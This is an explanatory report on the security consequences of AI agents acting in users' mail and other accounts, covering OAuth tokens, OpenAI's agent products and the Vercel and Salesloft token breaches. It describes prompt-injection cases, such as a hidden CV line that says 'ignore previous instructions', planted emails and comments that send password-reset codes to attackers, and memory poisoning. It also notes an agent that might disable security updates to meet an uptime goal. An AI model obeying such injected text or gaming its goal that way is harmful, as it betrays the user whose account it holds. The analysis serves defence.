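# Security consequences of AI agents that act autonomously on users' accounts

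## What changes when software acts inside a person's accounts

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks of several steps by operating websites, apps and other tools. A language model, which generates text by predicting what comes next, chooses each step. When a customer asks about a refund, a chatbot explains the shop's rules, while an agent opens the shop's website, finds the order, fills in the form and submits it. To do that, the agent needs access to the customer's account. Since January 2025, when OpenAI released a preview of an agent named Operator, AI companies have offered programs that read mail, place orders and change settings under their users' names.

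A thief who gets into a mailbox and works by hand can already read the mail, write to the owner's friends in the owner's name, and reset the password of any account that sends its reset links there. An assessment of agents should therefore estimate how much more damage follows when an agent acts inside the account than under ordinary access, where a person (owner or thief) performs every action.

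In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. By that standard, hardly anyone should connect an agent to a personal mailbox, even though this is one of the main uses of consumer agents.

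### Passwords, sessions and tokens

A password usually protects an account, and many services add a second factor, such as a code from the owner's phone, so that a stolen password is not enough. After checking these at login, the website starts a session, during which the browser presents a secret it shares with the site instead of the password. NIST, the US standards institute, prefers this to repeated logins because people who must keep proving their identity find workarounds that defeat the purpose. But the session secret takes the place of both the password and the second factor, so a thief who copies it can use the account without logging in, and so can a program already running inside the logged-in browser.

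An OAuth token does a similar job between two services. Suppose a scheduling app needs to read someone's calendar. The owner logs in at the calendar provider, approves a list of permissions, and the provider issues the app a digital key, the token, which opens only what the owner approved. The app never learns the password, and the provider can let the token expire or revoke it. Many tokens are "bearer" tokens, though, meaning that they work for whoever presents them, rather like a cloakroom ticket. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, describe ways to bind a token to one machine or program so that a stolen copy is useless elsewhere. They also model what they take to be common practice among developers of agents, in which one broad bearer credential passes unchanged from the main agent to its helpers and tools. (Both work for VotalAI, which sells controls for agents,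 so they have an interest in the gap being wide.)

An agent can enter an account in three ways, of which the logged-in browser is the broadest. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, the help page for a browser extension, lists the permissions the user must grant, including permission to read the text of web pages and to control the browser. According to a mirror site's copy of Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with Chrome (beta)*, a related product shares the browser's login state and can therefore open any site where the user is already signed in. It stops at login pages and asks the user to take over, so a second factor protects only the sites where the user is logged out.

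A connector is a standing link from the agent to one service, usually authorized by an OAuth token. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for attaching tools to agents. A connector reaches only the service the user linked, with only the permissions the user approved, so it gives the agent narrower access than a browser logged in to many accounts. But it can keep working after the user closes the browser.

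A user can also give the agent a password. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document for that agent, describes a test in which the prompt gave Operator an email address and password for a laboratory supplier's website and told it to proceed as far as the upload page. Operator reached that page in all ten runs. A password comes with no list of permissions. The owner can revoke it only by changing it, and until then anyone who later reads the conversation can find a working password there.

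### Four routes to harm

OpenAI sorted Operator's risks by which party was at fault: misuse, where the user requests something harmful; unintended action, where the model makes a harmful mistake; and prompt injection, where the website is hostile. The scheme leaves out theft of access, presumably because access can be stolen without an agent, but a comparison with ordinary access has to include it.

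In a theft of access, someone else obtains the password, session secret or token and can use it without the agent. Agents add to the risk in two ways. First, they accumulate keys, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal agents' keys and tokens when organisations leave them unchanged, share them between agents or store them carelessly. Second, a thief who takes over the user's account at the AI company also gains control of the agent, with its connectors still attached. The breaches at Vercel and Composio allow a comparison of the damage such a theft does with and without agents.

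Prompt injection lets an attacker direct an agent without stealing the user's password. The attacker places text in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows it as if the user had written it. If the agent reads the user's email, the attacker only needs to know the user's address. The attacker's control is imprecise, because they usually cannot watch the agent work, have to guess which tools it has, and may need several attempts. Changing the password afterwards does not prevent further injections, because they don't depend on the password.

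Misuse is deliberate harm by whoever controls the agent, whether its owner or a thief. OpenAI's rules for Operator, for example, forbade using it for fraud, spam and impersonation. Someone who wants to misuse an agent needs access to one with the right abilities, which may depend on a subscription, and a request that it will not refuse. Operator refused 97 per cent of harmful agent tasks in OpenAI's internal test, though the company cautioned that test results do not guarantee the same results in use.

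That leaves unintended action, where there is no attacker and the user has asked for something perfectly ordinary. OpenAI ran the model behind Operator, without its safeguards, on 100 prompts that resembled everyday errands. It made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could undo 8 of them within minutes. The remaining 5 were harder to repair or possibly serious:

- an email to the wrong recipient
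- labels stripped from emails in bulk, in two separate cases
- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date
- the wrong item in a food order

OpenAI then made the agent ask for the user's approval before consequential actions, a safeguard called confirmation, and estimated that this reduced the risk by roughly 90 per cent. The model dates from early 2025, so its error rate is no guide to current agents. The finding that its errors were mundane is more durable. The Australian Signals Directorate describes another way agents can go wrong, which is to follow the wording of a goal but defeat its purpose. For example, an agent told to keep a system running as much of the time as possible might switch off security updates because they require restarts.

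### Why a language model obeys the text it reads

The name "prompt injection" is modeled on SQL injection, a much older attack in which someone types part of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database cannot interpret the text as a command, whatever it contains.

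Current language models have no cure for prompt injection equivalent to the one for SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why. The developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model computes a likely next token from everything so far. Nothing in that calculation marks some tokens as instructions and others as data. In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate's CV contains a hidden line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, which the model may well do.

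Developers can reduce the risk by training a model to give priority to its user, marking outside text as such, or scanning for suspicious wording. For Operator, OpenAI assembled 31 injection scenarios that had at some point worked against earlier versions of the model. The attacks succeeded in 62 per cent of the scenarios with no defences, 47 per cent with warnings in the model's instructions, and 23 per cent against the final version. Because these are old attacks, the percentages do not estimate how often attacks succeed in actual use. OpenAI considered only one of the remaining successes concerning, and a separate monitor caught it. Still, these defences only lower the odds of a successful attack, and an attacker can rephrase and try again. David C says there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a fix like the one for databases, though he offers this as a forecast,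 not a proof.

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which the user gets a model to break its rules in order to misuse it. In a prompt injection the user is the victim, and may only have asked for a summary of the morning's email.

### The confused deputy

Computer security named this sort of failure long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers ran a compiler, a program that translates code, and could name a file to receive its debugging notes. The engineers had given the compiler permission to write files in a system directory so it could keep usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging notes. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory,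 the operating system allowed the write, and the billing records were lost.

No one had stolen anything, and the compiler worked as written. Hardy thought the problem was that the compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from the customer and some from the company, and no way to specify which it was using for a given file. He proposed replacing names with capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for its statistics file, and the customer would have to supply one for the debugging notes. A customer with no right to the billing file would have had no capability for it to give the compiler.

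An agent in a mailbox is in the same position as Hardy's compiler, because it acts with the user's authority while processing text from strangers. It is arguably a worse deputy. The compiler received the file name as a file name, in a known place, and engineers could attach a permission to it. In a language model the stranger's text has no fixed place, which is why David C speaks of an "inherently confusable deputy" and wants designers to limit what the agent can do through ordinary software outside the model. He likes a rule that came out of an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should shrink to that party's. A stranger has no right to forward someone's mail, so an agent reading a stranger's message shouldn't be able to forward it either. Following this rule would make a mail agent less useful,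 since replying to strangers is a good part of what people want one for. Google has tried to put limits of this general kind on the agent in Chrome.

Dykstra (2026) argues in *Accountable partial understanding* that delegation to people rests on supports that software lacks, even though a human assistant with access to the boss's mailbox can also fall for a forged message. An employer can question a colleague and hold that colleague responsible. People say when they are unsure, whereas a model's prose sounds about equally confident whether or not its claims have grounds. People also work slowly enough for other people to review what they do. Deceiving a colleague takes some social effort, while anyone who can influence an agent's inputs can steer it. Dykstra's claim is that institutions have had a long time to adjust to delegating to people, not that doing so is safe.

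### What an attacker needs to steal data

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions that together make it easy to steal data through an agent: the agent can read private data, it takes in content that an attacker may have written, and it can send information out. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. An agent that never reads outside content doesn't receive the attacker's instructions, and one that can't send information out can't pass on what it reads. The third condition is the hardest to recognise because data can leave by routes less obvious than email. A request for an image from the attacker's website can carry stolen text in its address, and so can a link that the user clicks.

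A mailbox meets all three conditions by itself, because it holds private data, accepts messages from anyone and sends messages to anyone. Willison imagines an email that asks an assistant to forward its owner's password-reset messages to the sender and then delete them. If the assistant complies with this prompt injection, the attacker can use the messages to get into the owner's accounts and no longer needs the assistant.

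Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such leaks, from ChatGPT to Microsoft's Copilot, and says that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. Such fixes protect a product whose maker controls every part, but they do much less for a person who attaches one company's mail connector to another company's agent, since no vendor has designed the combination. Willison advises such users to avoid the combination altogether. His conditions cover only data theft. An attacker who wants an agent to delete mail or buy something doesn't need a way to send information out.

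### Five measures of damage

Five measures make it possible to set harm through an agent beside harm through ordinary access to the same account.

Reach is the set of accounts and actions open to whoever controls the agent; security writers often call it the "blast radius". Someone with ordinary access to an email account can reach the messages and, with some work, the accounts whose reset links arrive there. Someone who controls an agent that also has the owner's calendar, cloud drive and shopping account can reach all of them from the start. In a simulation by Dantuluri and Sundi, a hijacked helper agent with a broad bearer credential could perform all 8,100 actions in the environment, compared with an average of 1.5 when each hand-over narrowed the permissions to the task. The ratio means little because it depends on the size of the environment they built, but narrow permissions do keep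 reach from growing every time the user connects something new.

Speed determines how much gets done before anyone can intervene. A thief who wants the tax returns and contracts from ten years of mail has to search and read, perhaps for days, while an agent can sort through the same messages as fast as it can open them. This advantage applies mainly to jobs that require understanding each message, since thieves have long used simple scripts for uniform jobs such as copying whole mailboxes.

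Persistence is how long an attacker's control lasts, especially after the victim changes the password. Thieves working by hand have long set up hidden forwarding rules to keep receiving a victim's email. An agent gives attackers more ways to persist. A connector's token may keep working after the password changes, until someone revokes it, and many agents keep a memory between tasks. In *From Thinker to Society*, a survey of research on agent security, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how attackers can poison that memory so that the harm appears much later. For example, one malicious email could affect how the agent handles next month's mail.

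An attack carried out through the owner's agent can be harder for the owner or the service to detect. A login to a mailbox from an unfamiliar country often triggers a warning, but a message the agent forwards from the usual account, with its usual permissions, looks like a routine task. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a hypothetical example in which an attacker uses a company's purchasing agent to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action.

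Reversibility is how fully and easily someone can undo the harm. Restoring a misfiled email takes seconds and a deleted one may still be in the trash, but nobody can make a forwarded medical letter private again. An agent's individual actions are no harder to undo than a person's, but the user has less opportunity to catch a mistake beforehand. Someone typing an email by hand can notice the wrong address before sending it, while an agent's user can do so only if the agent stops for confirmation and the user reads what it shows.

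## Who gets an account-using agent: from OpenAI's Operator to free assistants

Few people could use Operator when OpenAI released it in January 2025. Peters reported in *OpenAI’s new Operator AI agent can do things on the web* that access would begin in the US with subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month. OpenAI called the release a "research preview", meaning that it was still studying the agent while customers used it. By September 2026, Meta was offering Americans an agent named Muse for free. Whether starting with a small group of paying customers works as a safety measure depends on what the agents could do at each stage and who had them.

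### Operator's remote browser

Operator viewed web pages, typed, clicked and scrolled in its own browser, which ran on one of OpenAI's computers. The browser started with no logins, so Operator could use each of the user's accounts only after the user signed in to it there.

Operator stopped at login pages and prompted the user to take over. The user typed the password into the remote browser and handed back control. Besides its confirmation prompts, Operator required the user to watch it work on sensitive sites such as webmail.

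Taking over the browser to enter a password keeps it out of the conversation and the model's input, where a prompt injection might extract it. This protects the account much less, because the session stays open in the remote browser after the user hands back control, and a hijacked agent can still use it. Only the approvals and the user's supervision guarded against that, and watching a program write an email can take as long as writing it. By 2026 OpenAI was selling agents that work while the user is doing something else.

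### ChatGPT agent adds connectors

OpenAI released Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, on 17 July 2025. It combined Operator's browser with deep research, a tool that reads many web pages and writes a report, and could also use connectors to services such as Gmail (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, 2025). The connectors only supplied information. The agent could use one to summarise an inbox, but the user had to take over the browser and log in before the agent could do anything on the site itself.

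OpenAI kept the approvals, required supervision for tasks such as sending email, and trained the model to refuse bank transfers. It also acknowledged that with more tools and more users, the agent's "overall risk profile is higher" than Operator's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would caution his own family against "high-stakes uses" until the company had studied the agent in real-world use, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's new agent is here to help you buy tuxedos*. Anyone with a $20 subscription would soon be able to try it.

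The agent navigated websites by taking screenshots, which stayed in the conversation until the user deleted it. According to the product's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, the system took no screenshots while the user had control, so they did not capture passwords typed then. Cookies, the small files in which a browser stores session secrets, persisted. A shop where the user had logged in on Monday might still treat the agent as logged in on Friday, unless the user had pressed the button that deleted all browsing data and ended every session.

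The help page describes a possible attack. A user asks the agent to pick a restaurant for a group dinner after checking the calendar and recent emails. While researching, the agent comes across a malicious comment that directs it to retrieve a password-reset code from Gmail and send it to a hostile website. The errand looks harmless but meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. OpenAI advised users to enable only the apps a task needs and to avoid open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything," though it has since launched a product for roughly that purpose.

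Pro subscribers could send ChatGPT agent 400 messages a month and other subscribers 40. Each message could start a long task. Clarifications during a task did not count toward the limit, but every run of a scheduled task did, so a task scheduled to run daily would have used about three-quarters of a Plus subscriber's allowance. These caps were presumably meant to ration computing, but they also limited how much a thief could do with somebody else's agent in a month.

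### Atlas and its logged-out mode

In October 2025 OpenAI put the agent into a browser meant for all-day use. In *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, OpenAI offered the browser to all Mac users, including free users, and invited them to import their saved passwords and browsing history. Agent mode, in which ChatGPT operated the browser itself, was in preview for Plus, Pro and Business subscribers.

This reversed Operator's starting point, because a person's main browser is already logged in to most of what that person uses. Atlas therefore had a logged-out mode, in which the agent opened pages without the user's cookies, so websites did not connect it to the user's accounts. It could compare the prices of train tickets but could not open the user's past bookings. An attacker who took over a logged-out agent through prompt injection would have no account to misuse, but might still extract whatever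 the user had written in the request. Logged-out mode is one of the cleanest ways to limit an agent's access, and it suits research and price comparison well. It does not help with errands that require an account, which are what distinguish an agent from a search engine.

According to ExpressVPN, which sells privacy software, the Atlas agent also could not use saved passwords or autofill data, download files, install extensions or open other programs on the computer. It could therefore act in accounts where the owner was already logged in, but could not use saved passwords to log in to others.

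OpenAI announced Atlas's retirement on 9 July 2026 and planned to switch it off on 9 August, less than ten months after its launch by Notebookcheck's count. The closure created a small security problem because users could export their cookies, and a thief with a live session can get into an account without logging in. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* told users to treat cookies and session files as sensitive data.

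### Agents that work while the user is away

ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI introduced the same day it announced the end of Atlas, is an agent for longer jobs across apps, files and websites. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), Plus and Pro subscribers gained the option on 25 August to log Work's cloud browser in to websites. The user enters the credentials on a login screen that the model cannot see, or lets a password manager fill them in, and the session may stay open for later tasks. OpenAI's examples include booking an appointment at the motor-vehicle office and checking the cost of an X-ray through an insurance portal. It suggests that users hand off the task and "step away", though Work still asks for confirmation before making a payment or reservation.

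On the same day, Plus and Pro subscribers could start setting tasks that run whenever a new Gmail message arrives. Before that, an attacker's email generally could not reach the agent until the user asked it about the inbox. With such a task in place, anyone who knows the user's address can trigger the agent by sending an email. Actions that need approval pause until the user reviews them, so the remaining exposure is in the actions the user has allowed the agent to take without asking.

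OpenAI calls its newest agents dots, in lower case, though press reports sometimes use "ChatGPT Dots". OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, published on 29 September 2026, describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, keeps a memory, and connects to other services through plugins (OpenAI's current word for connectors and the instructions packaged with them). The plugins covered more than 4,000 apps at launch, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*, and more than 10,000 by December, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026).

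A dot can act without being asked. In examples from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, it can notice that an internet bill has gone up and look for a better deal, or notice that a television bought last month is now cheaper and, once the user approves, ask for a refund. To find such things, a dot has to read the user's mail more or less continuously.

Under Operator a person watched the agent, whereas a dot's owner writes rules in advance and checks a list of activity afterwards. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists Custom Rules, which set what a dot may do alone, and a separate check before it acts. When a dot has no assignment, it uses read-only tools to look for useful things to do, and it cannot send messages, change anything in an app or control a browser. This is a good restriction because it means a hijacked dot can do least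 when nobody has asked it for anything. *OpenAI dots ra mắt 2026 giúp ChatGPT tự động làm việc* (2026), from the Vietnamese news site Soha, adds that users must still change passwords themselves.

Password managers fill in a dot's logins without showing the password to the model. As with Operator's takeover, this stops a prompt injection from stealing the password, but whoever directs the dot can still use the logged-in session.

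### Who could use which agent, and when

The OpenAI entries below come mainly from the company's own pages. Those for Muse and for Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, come from Soha and are less certain.

| Agent | Access at launch | What changed later | Usage limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | January 2025: Pro ($200 a month), US | Closed in 2025, when ChatGPT agent absorbed it | |
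| ChatGPT agent | July 2025: Pro, then Plus ($20) and Team; not the European Economic Area or Switzerland | Opened in all supported countries, then withdrawn in favour of ChatGPT Work | Pro 400 messages a month, Plus 40 |
| Atlas, agent mode | October 2025: Plus, Pro and Business, on Macs | Withdrawn August 2026 | |
| ChatGPT Work | July 2026: every plan in the desktop app; most paid plans on web and mobile | August 2026: Plus and Pro can sign its cloud browser in to websites | Allowance depends on the plan |
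| Dots | 29 September 2026: Pro and Business Premium, adults only; Pro users in the EEA, UK and Switzerland excluded | 2 December 2026: Plus and Business Standard added, available worldwide | No charge against the plan's allowance for the first month; limits temporarily raised in December |
| Muse | 8 September 2026: US only; free, $20 and $100 versions | | |
| Grok Bot | 11 August 2026: test phase | | |

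Soha reported that only the $200 version of Pro included dots at first, and that the $100 version would include them later. OpenAI also sells a $500 version, which offers more usage and a faster model but no additional kind of account access.

Operator's abilities took six months to get from the $200 plan to the $20 plan, and Dots took 64 days. The delay didn't shrink steadily between the two, because the products released in between reached cheaper plans immediately. Atlas's agent mode was open to Plus subscribers from the first day, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows* reported that every plan had ChatGPT Work in the desktop app at launch. Dots then launched on the most expensive plans first. OpenAI seems to return to those plans when an agent gains a new degree of independence.

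Other companies' browser agents also became available on cheaper plans or for free. Perplexity first offered Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, to subscribers of its $200 plan in July 2025, and by October anyone could use it for free. Anthropic began testing Claude for Chrome with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan in August 2025 and opened it to all paying customers in December. Google gave Project Mariner, a prototype web agent, to US subscribers of its $250 Ultra plan in May 2025. US subscribers of its much cheaper Pro plan got a similar agent inside Chrome in January 2026.

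ChatGPT's personal-finance feature reached free users 20 weeks after launch. Pro subscribers in the US could connect bank and investment accounts from 15 May 2026, Plus subscribers from 26 June, and free users from 2 October. At launch the feature could read balances and transactions but could not move money or pay bills. Read-only access probably made the feature easier to offer to everyone, although a list of someone's bank transactions is useful to a fraudster even without the ability to move money.

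OpenAI has not announced dots for free users. Sakshi Post's *OpenAI Dots* (2026) lists Free and Go, the cheapest paid plan, as excluded. Altman told reporters in September to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). The same report says that Meta intends to pay for Muse by taking a cut of transactions. That gives Meta a reason to want the agent to buy things and to ask users for few confirmations before each purchase, though it may not act on that incentive.

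### How many people have connected their accounts

More than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT and more than 1.2 billion use it each week, according to an OpenAI briefing reported in Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Most paying users became eligible for dots on 2 December, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many have created one. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Muse was downloaded about 2.8 million times in two weeks, according to The Indian Express, though people who downloaded it may not have connected a mailbox.

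The best-known figures on connected accounts come from Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm with a stake in Anthropic. The firm reported in 2026 that 36 per cent of consumers had connected email to AI and 20 per cent had connected financial accounts. Menlo profits from AI adoption, so it has an incentive to favour high figures. A connected account can also mean anything from a chatbot that can search old messages to an agent that answers new ones. Even if the true email figure were half as high, AI systems would have access to a very large number of mailboxes.

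OpenAI published one figure in September 2026 on what people permit after connecting their data. More than 70 per cent of those using its Health feature, which links medical records and fitness data to ChatGPT, had chosen to let ChatGPT use that data without asking each time. New Health connections then began to follow the user's general plugin setting, which by default allows low-risk actions without approval. Sensitive actions, such as emailing a training plan to a running partner, still require it. The figure concerns reading data, and people might be more careful about sending or buying. But most of the safeguards in these agents are approval prompts, and the figure suggests that many users remove them when a product allows it.

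### What a subscription adds, and which protections cost extra

ChatGPT's paid plans differ from the free one mostly in what the agent is allowed to do. A free user can connect an iCloud mailbox and schedule three tasks, each running at most once a day. A Plus subscriber can also set a task to start when a Gmail message arrives, sign the cloud browser in to websites, and create a dot. In the US, a dot on Plus or Pro can pay through ChatGPT Wallet, a payment service OpenAI built with American Express, Chase, Mastercard and Visa. Paying customers therefore have more at risk, and the main protections for individuals are no better on the more expensive plans.

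OpenAI opened Lockdown Mode to all logged-in users, including free ones, on 4 June 2026. It restricts live web browsing, deep research, file downloads and some images from the web, to make it harder for a prompt injection to send private data out. In Willison's terms, it removes the third condition, the route by which data leaves. But it also restricted agent mode, which was then ChatGPT's main way of operating websites. The strongest protection against data theft by injection is therefore free but makes ChatGPT much less useful, and someone who subscribed to get an agent is unlikely to leave it on.

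Advanced Account Security, an option for personal accounts since 30 April 2026, guards against stolen access. It requires a passkey (a login secret that stays on the user's device or in a password manager) or a physical security key. It turns off passwords, codes by email or text message, and account recovery by email, shortens sessions, and notifies the owner of new logins. Turning off email recovery is the most important of these changes for an account with an agent, because a thief who gets into the owner's mailbox can no longer use a reset link to reach the agent and everything connected to it. However, an owner who loses every passkey and recovery key may lose the account for good. I suspect this puts off many people who would benefit.

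Since June 2026, users have also been able to see a list of their active sessions and end any of them. The list leaves out connected apps and sessions at other companies, so someone recovering from an account break-in has to check those separately.

Organisations get controls that personal plans don't include. With ChatGPT agent, the owner of an Enterprise workspace could switch the agent on or off for everyone, allow it only for certain roles, choose which apps it could use and ask OpenAI to block particular websites. The agent was off until an administrator turned it on. However, OpenAI's compliance logs included the conversation but not the agent's individual actions, such as its use of the virtual computer and its requests to apps. An investigator could read what an employee had asked for but would need other records to find out what the agent did.

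Dots began in Enterprise workspaces the same way, as a beta that was off by default. On 2 December OpenAI turned them on by default, though administrators can still turn them off. Enterprise customers can use dots at no extra cost until 13 January 2027. The new default is hard to reconcile with the Australian Signals Directorate's advice to confine agents to low-risk tasks, because following that advice requires someone in the organisation to decide first what those tasks are.

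### Vetted access is a different kind of gate

Unlike a price tier, which admits anyone who pays, vetted access admits only people whose identity or purpose the company has checked, whatever they pay. OpenAI uses it for abilities that could do serious harm if misused, as in Daybreak, its programme for less restricted cyber capabilities. Customers of Codex Security Cloud, a service that scans a company's code for weaknesses, can use Daybreak Blue models only inside that service, so they do not get a general-purpose tool for finding weaknesses in other people's systems.

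Access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, is similarly restricted. OpenAI offers approved US university laboratories up to 30 free ChatGPT seats. The head of a laboratory must apply for them, and using Rosalind requires a separate trusted-access approval.

Such checks work better than a price at preventing misuse by the account's owner. They do little about hijacking or an agent's own mistakes, because a vetted biologist's agent reads the same web pages as anyone else's. OpenAI also doesn't vet people for the abilities that matter most in this comparison, such as reading mail and logging in to shops. Someone who wants a dot has to be an adult with an eligible subscription. That is probably unavoidable, since OpenAI can't tell a dangerous customer from an ordinary one by a request to manage an inbox.

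### Whether price tiers lower the risk

One argument for limiting an agent to paid tiers at first is that a serious fault in its first weeks reaches fewer accounts. ChatGPT's paying customers are roughly one-twelfth of its weekly users, and Pro subscribers must be a smaller group still. Attackers also have less reason to plant instructions for an agent that few people use. This protection fades as the agent gains users, and Muse, which was free from the start, had little of it.

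A slow release also gives the company time to find faults. OpenAI used the months after launch to strengthen Operator's controls for ChatGPT agent, prepare more extensive defences against prompt injection, and open a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. This argument is weaker for dots, because OpenAI was still adding abilities. During the 64 days when dots were reserved for the higher plans, OpenAI started letting Pro users in the US text them, and Mediasat lists payments through Wallet among the abilities added after launch. The version that Plus subscribers received in December therefore had some abilities that the September version lacked and that had been in use for less than the full 64 days. OpenAI also plans to give each dot its own email address, which would give strangers another way to send it text.

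The remaining point in favour is that payment records tie an account, more or less, to the person whose card was used. This might deter an owner who wants to use an agent for fraud, and it would help the police afterwards. It will not deter someone using a stolen card or account.

It's also doubtful that safety is the main reason for the tiers. ChatGPT agent reached Plus and Team customers about a week late because OpenAI was short of capacity. According to BGR's *New ChatGPT Agent AI Is Now Available To Plus Users Worldwide*, Pro subscribers liked it so much that OpenAI had to postpone access for the others. Running an agent costs more than answering a question, so a company would charge more for one even if it were perfectly safe. A tier that exists for commercial reasons can still reduce risk for a while, but the company will remove the restriction when computing gets cheaper or a competitor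 offers the same thing for free, whether or not anyone has fixed the faults.

I know of no evidence that people who pay $200 a month read confirmations more carefully than people who pay nothing, and the Health figure suggests that many users would rather not see them. Heavy users may well be less careful, since they see more prompts.

Subscribers may also have more to lose. When the journalist Casey Newton tested a dot, it drafted an email to a lawyer about company policy, answered a bookkeeper's questions, and filled in an insurance broker's form after finding the lease and checking budget documents. Newsroom America reported this as evidence of the dot's usefulness, but the test also shows what an attacker would find in such an account. Nobody seems to have measured whether paying users' accounts are more valuable on average, but OpenAI is selling dots for work, and people who want an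 agent for work tend to have contracts and invoices in their mail.

Subscription tiers protect least against account theft. Whoever takes over a ChatGPT account gets the plan its owner pays for, along with any sessions still open in the cloud browser. Under ChatGPT agent's old limits, a stolen Pro account came with ten times as many tasks a month as a stolen Plus account. Confirmations don't help much either. OpenAI says the user confirms every payment a dot makes through Wallet, but when a thief is logged in as the user, the approval request may go to the thief. Confirmation protects the owner only if approving requires something the thief does not have, such as the owner's phone.

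## Stolen access: the Vercel and Composio breaches, and attackers who use agents

An attacker can steal the OAuth tokens that give an agent access to users' accounts without logging in to anyone's AI account. The company that sells the agent may store its customers' tokens on its own servers or with a supplier that specialises in connectors, and anyone who breaks into those servers can take tokens for many accounts at once. This happened at Salesloft in 2025, and at Context.ai and Composio in 2026. As far as the companies have reported, the attackers did not need the customers' agents to use the tokens.

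### Salesloft Drift, the earlier example

Drift is a sales chat agent made by the software company Salesloft. It held OAuth tokens for its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep records of their own clients. Intruders had access to Salesloft's account at GitHub, where programmers store code, from March to June 2025, according to findings by the Google-owned security firm Mandiant (The Hacker News, 2025). They later got into Drift's cloud servers at Amazon and took the tokens.

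*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 August until at least 18 August, the thieves exported large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and for keys to other systems. On 9 August they also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of accounts on Google Workspace, Google's office suite for organisations. They could open only the mailboxes that someone had connected to Drift. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August.

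CyberScoop quoted Larsen as saying that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them. Google's figure is therefore better read as a count of exposed organisations than of proven losses.

Some of the thieves' requests to Salesforce carried the label "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher", which suggests a script that repeated the same export at one organisation after another. Copying records takes the same steps each time, so stealing from hundreds of companies in ten days did not require an agent. The thieves could reach so many companies because a single supplier held tokens for all of them.

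### Vercel and one employee's "Allow All"

Vercel hosts websites and apps for developers. Its breach began at Context.ai, a small company that released an "AI Office Suite" in June 2025. The suite's agents built presentations and spreadsheets and could act in the user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer and apparently had not approved the tool. Context.ai said Vercel's Google settings seemed to have let an employee grant such broad access.

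The breach may have begun on 17 February 2026, when, according to the security firm Hudson Rock, an infostealer (malware that copies saved logins) infected a computer that allegedly belonged to a Context.ai employee. The user had been searching for ways to cheat in the game Roblox, according to The Record's *Cloud platform Vercel says company breached through third-party AI tool*. In March Context.ai discovered an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer, and shut down the environment and the consumer product. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown. Shutting down the servers would not have cancelled those tokens, because Google checks whether its tokens are valid.

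The thief used one of the tokens to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, and through it the employee's Vercel account. Vercel (2026) reported that the thief then moved into internal systems and read customers' environment variables. These are settings that a program looks up when it runs, and developers often store passwords and keys in them. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as "sensitive", after which nobody can read it back, and the company had no evidence that the thief obtained any of those. The other variables were readable, and Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, acknowledged that the thief gained further access by going through them, according to Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026).

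Vercel has not said when the attackers got in or how many customers were affected. A timeline by the security company Trend Micro puts the first use of the stolen token in March, and Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April. One customer said that OpenAI had warned of a leaked key on 10 April, nine days before the disclosure, but nobody else has confirmed this. If Hudson Rock is right about the infected computer, about two months passed between the infection and Vercel's disclosure.

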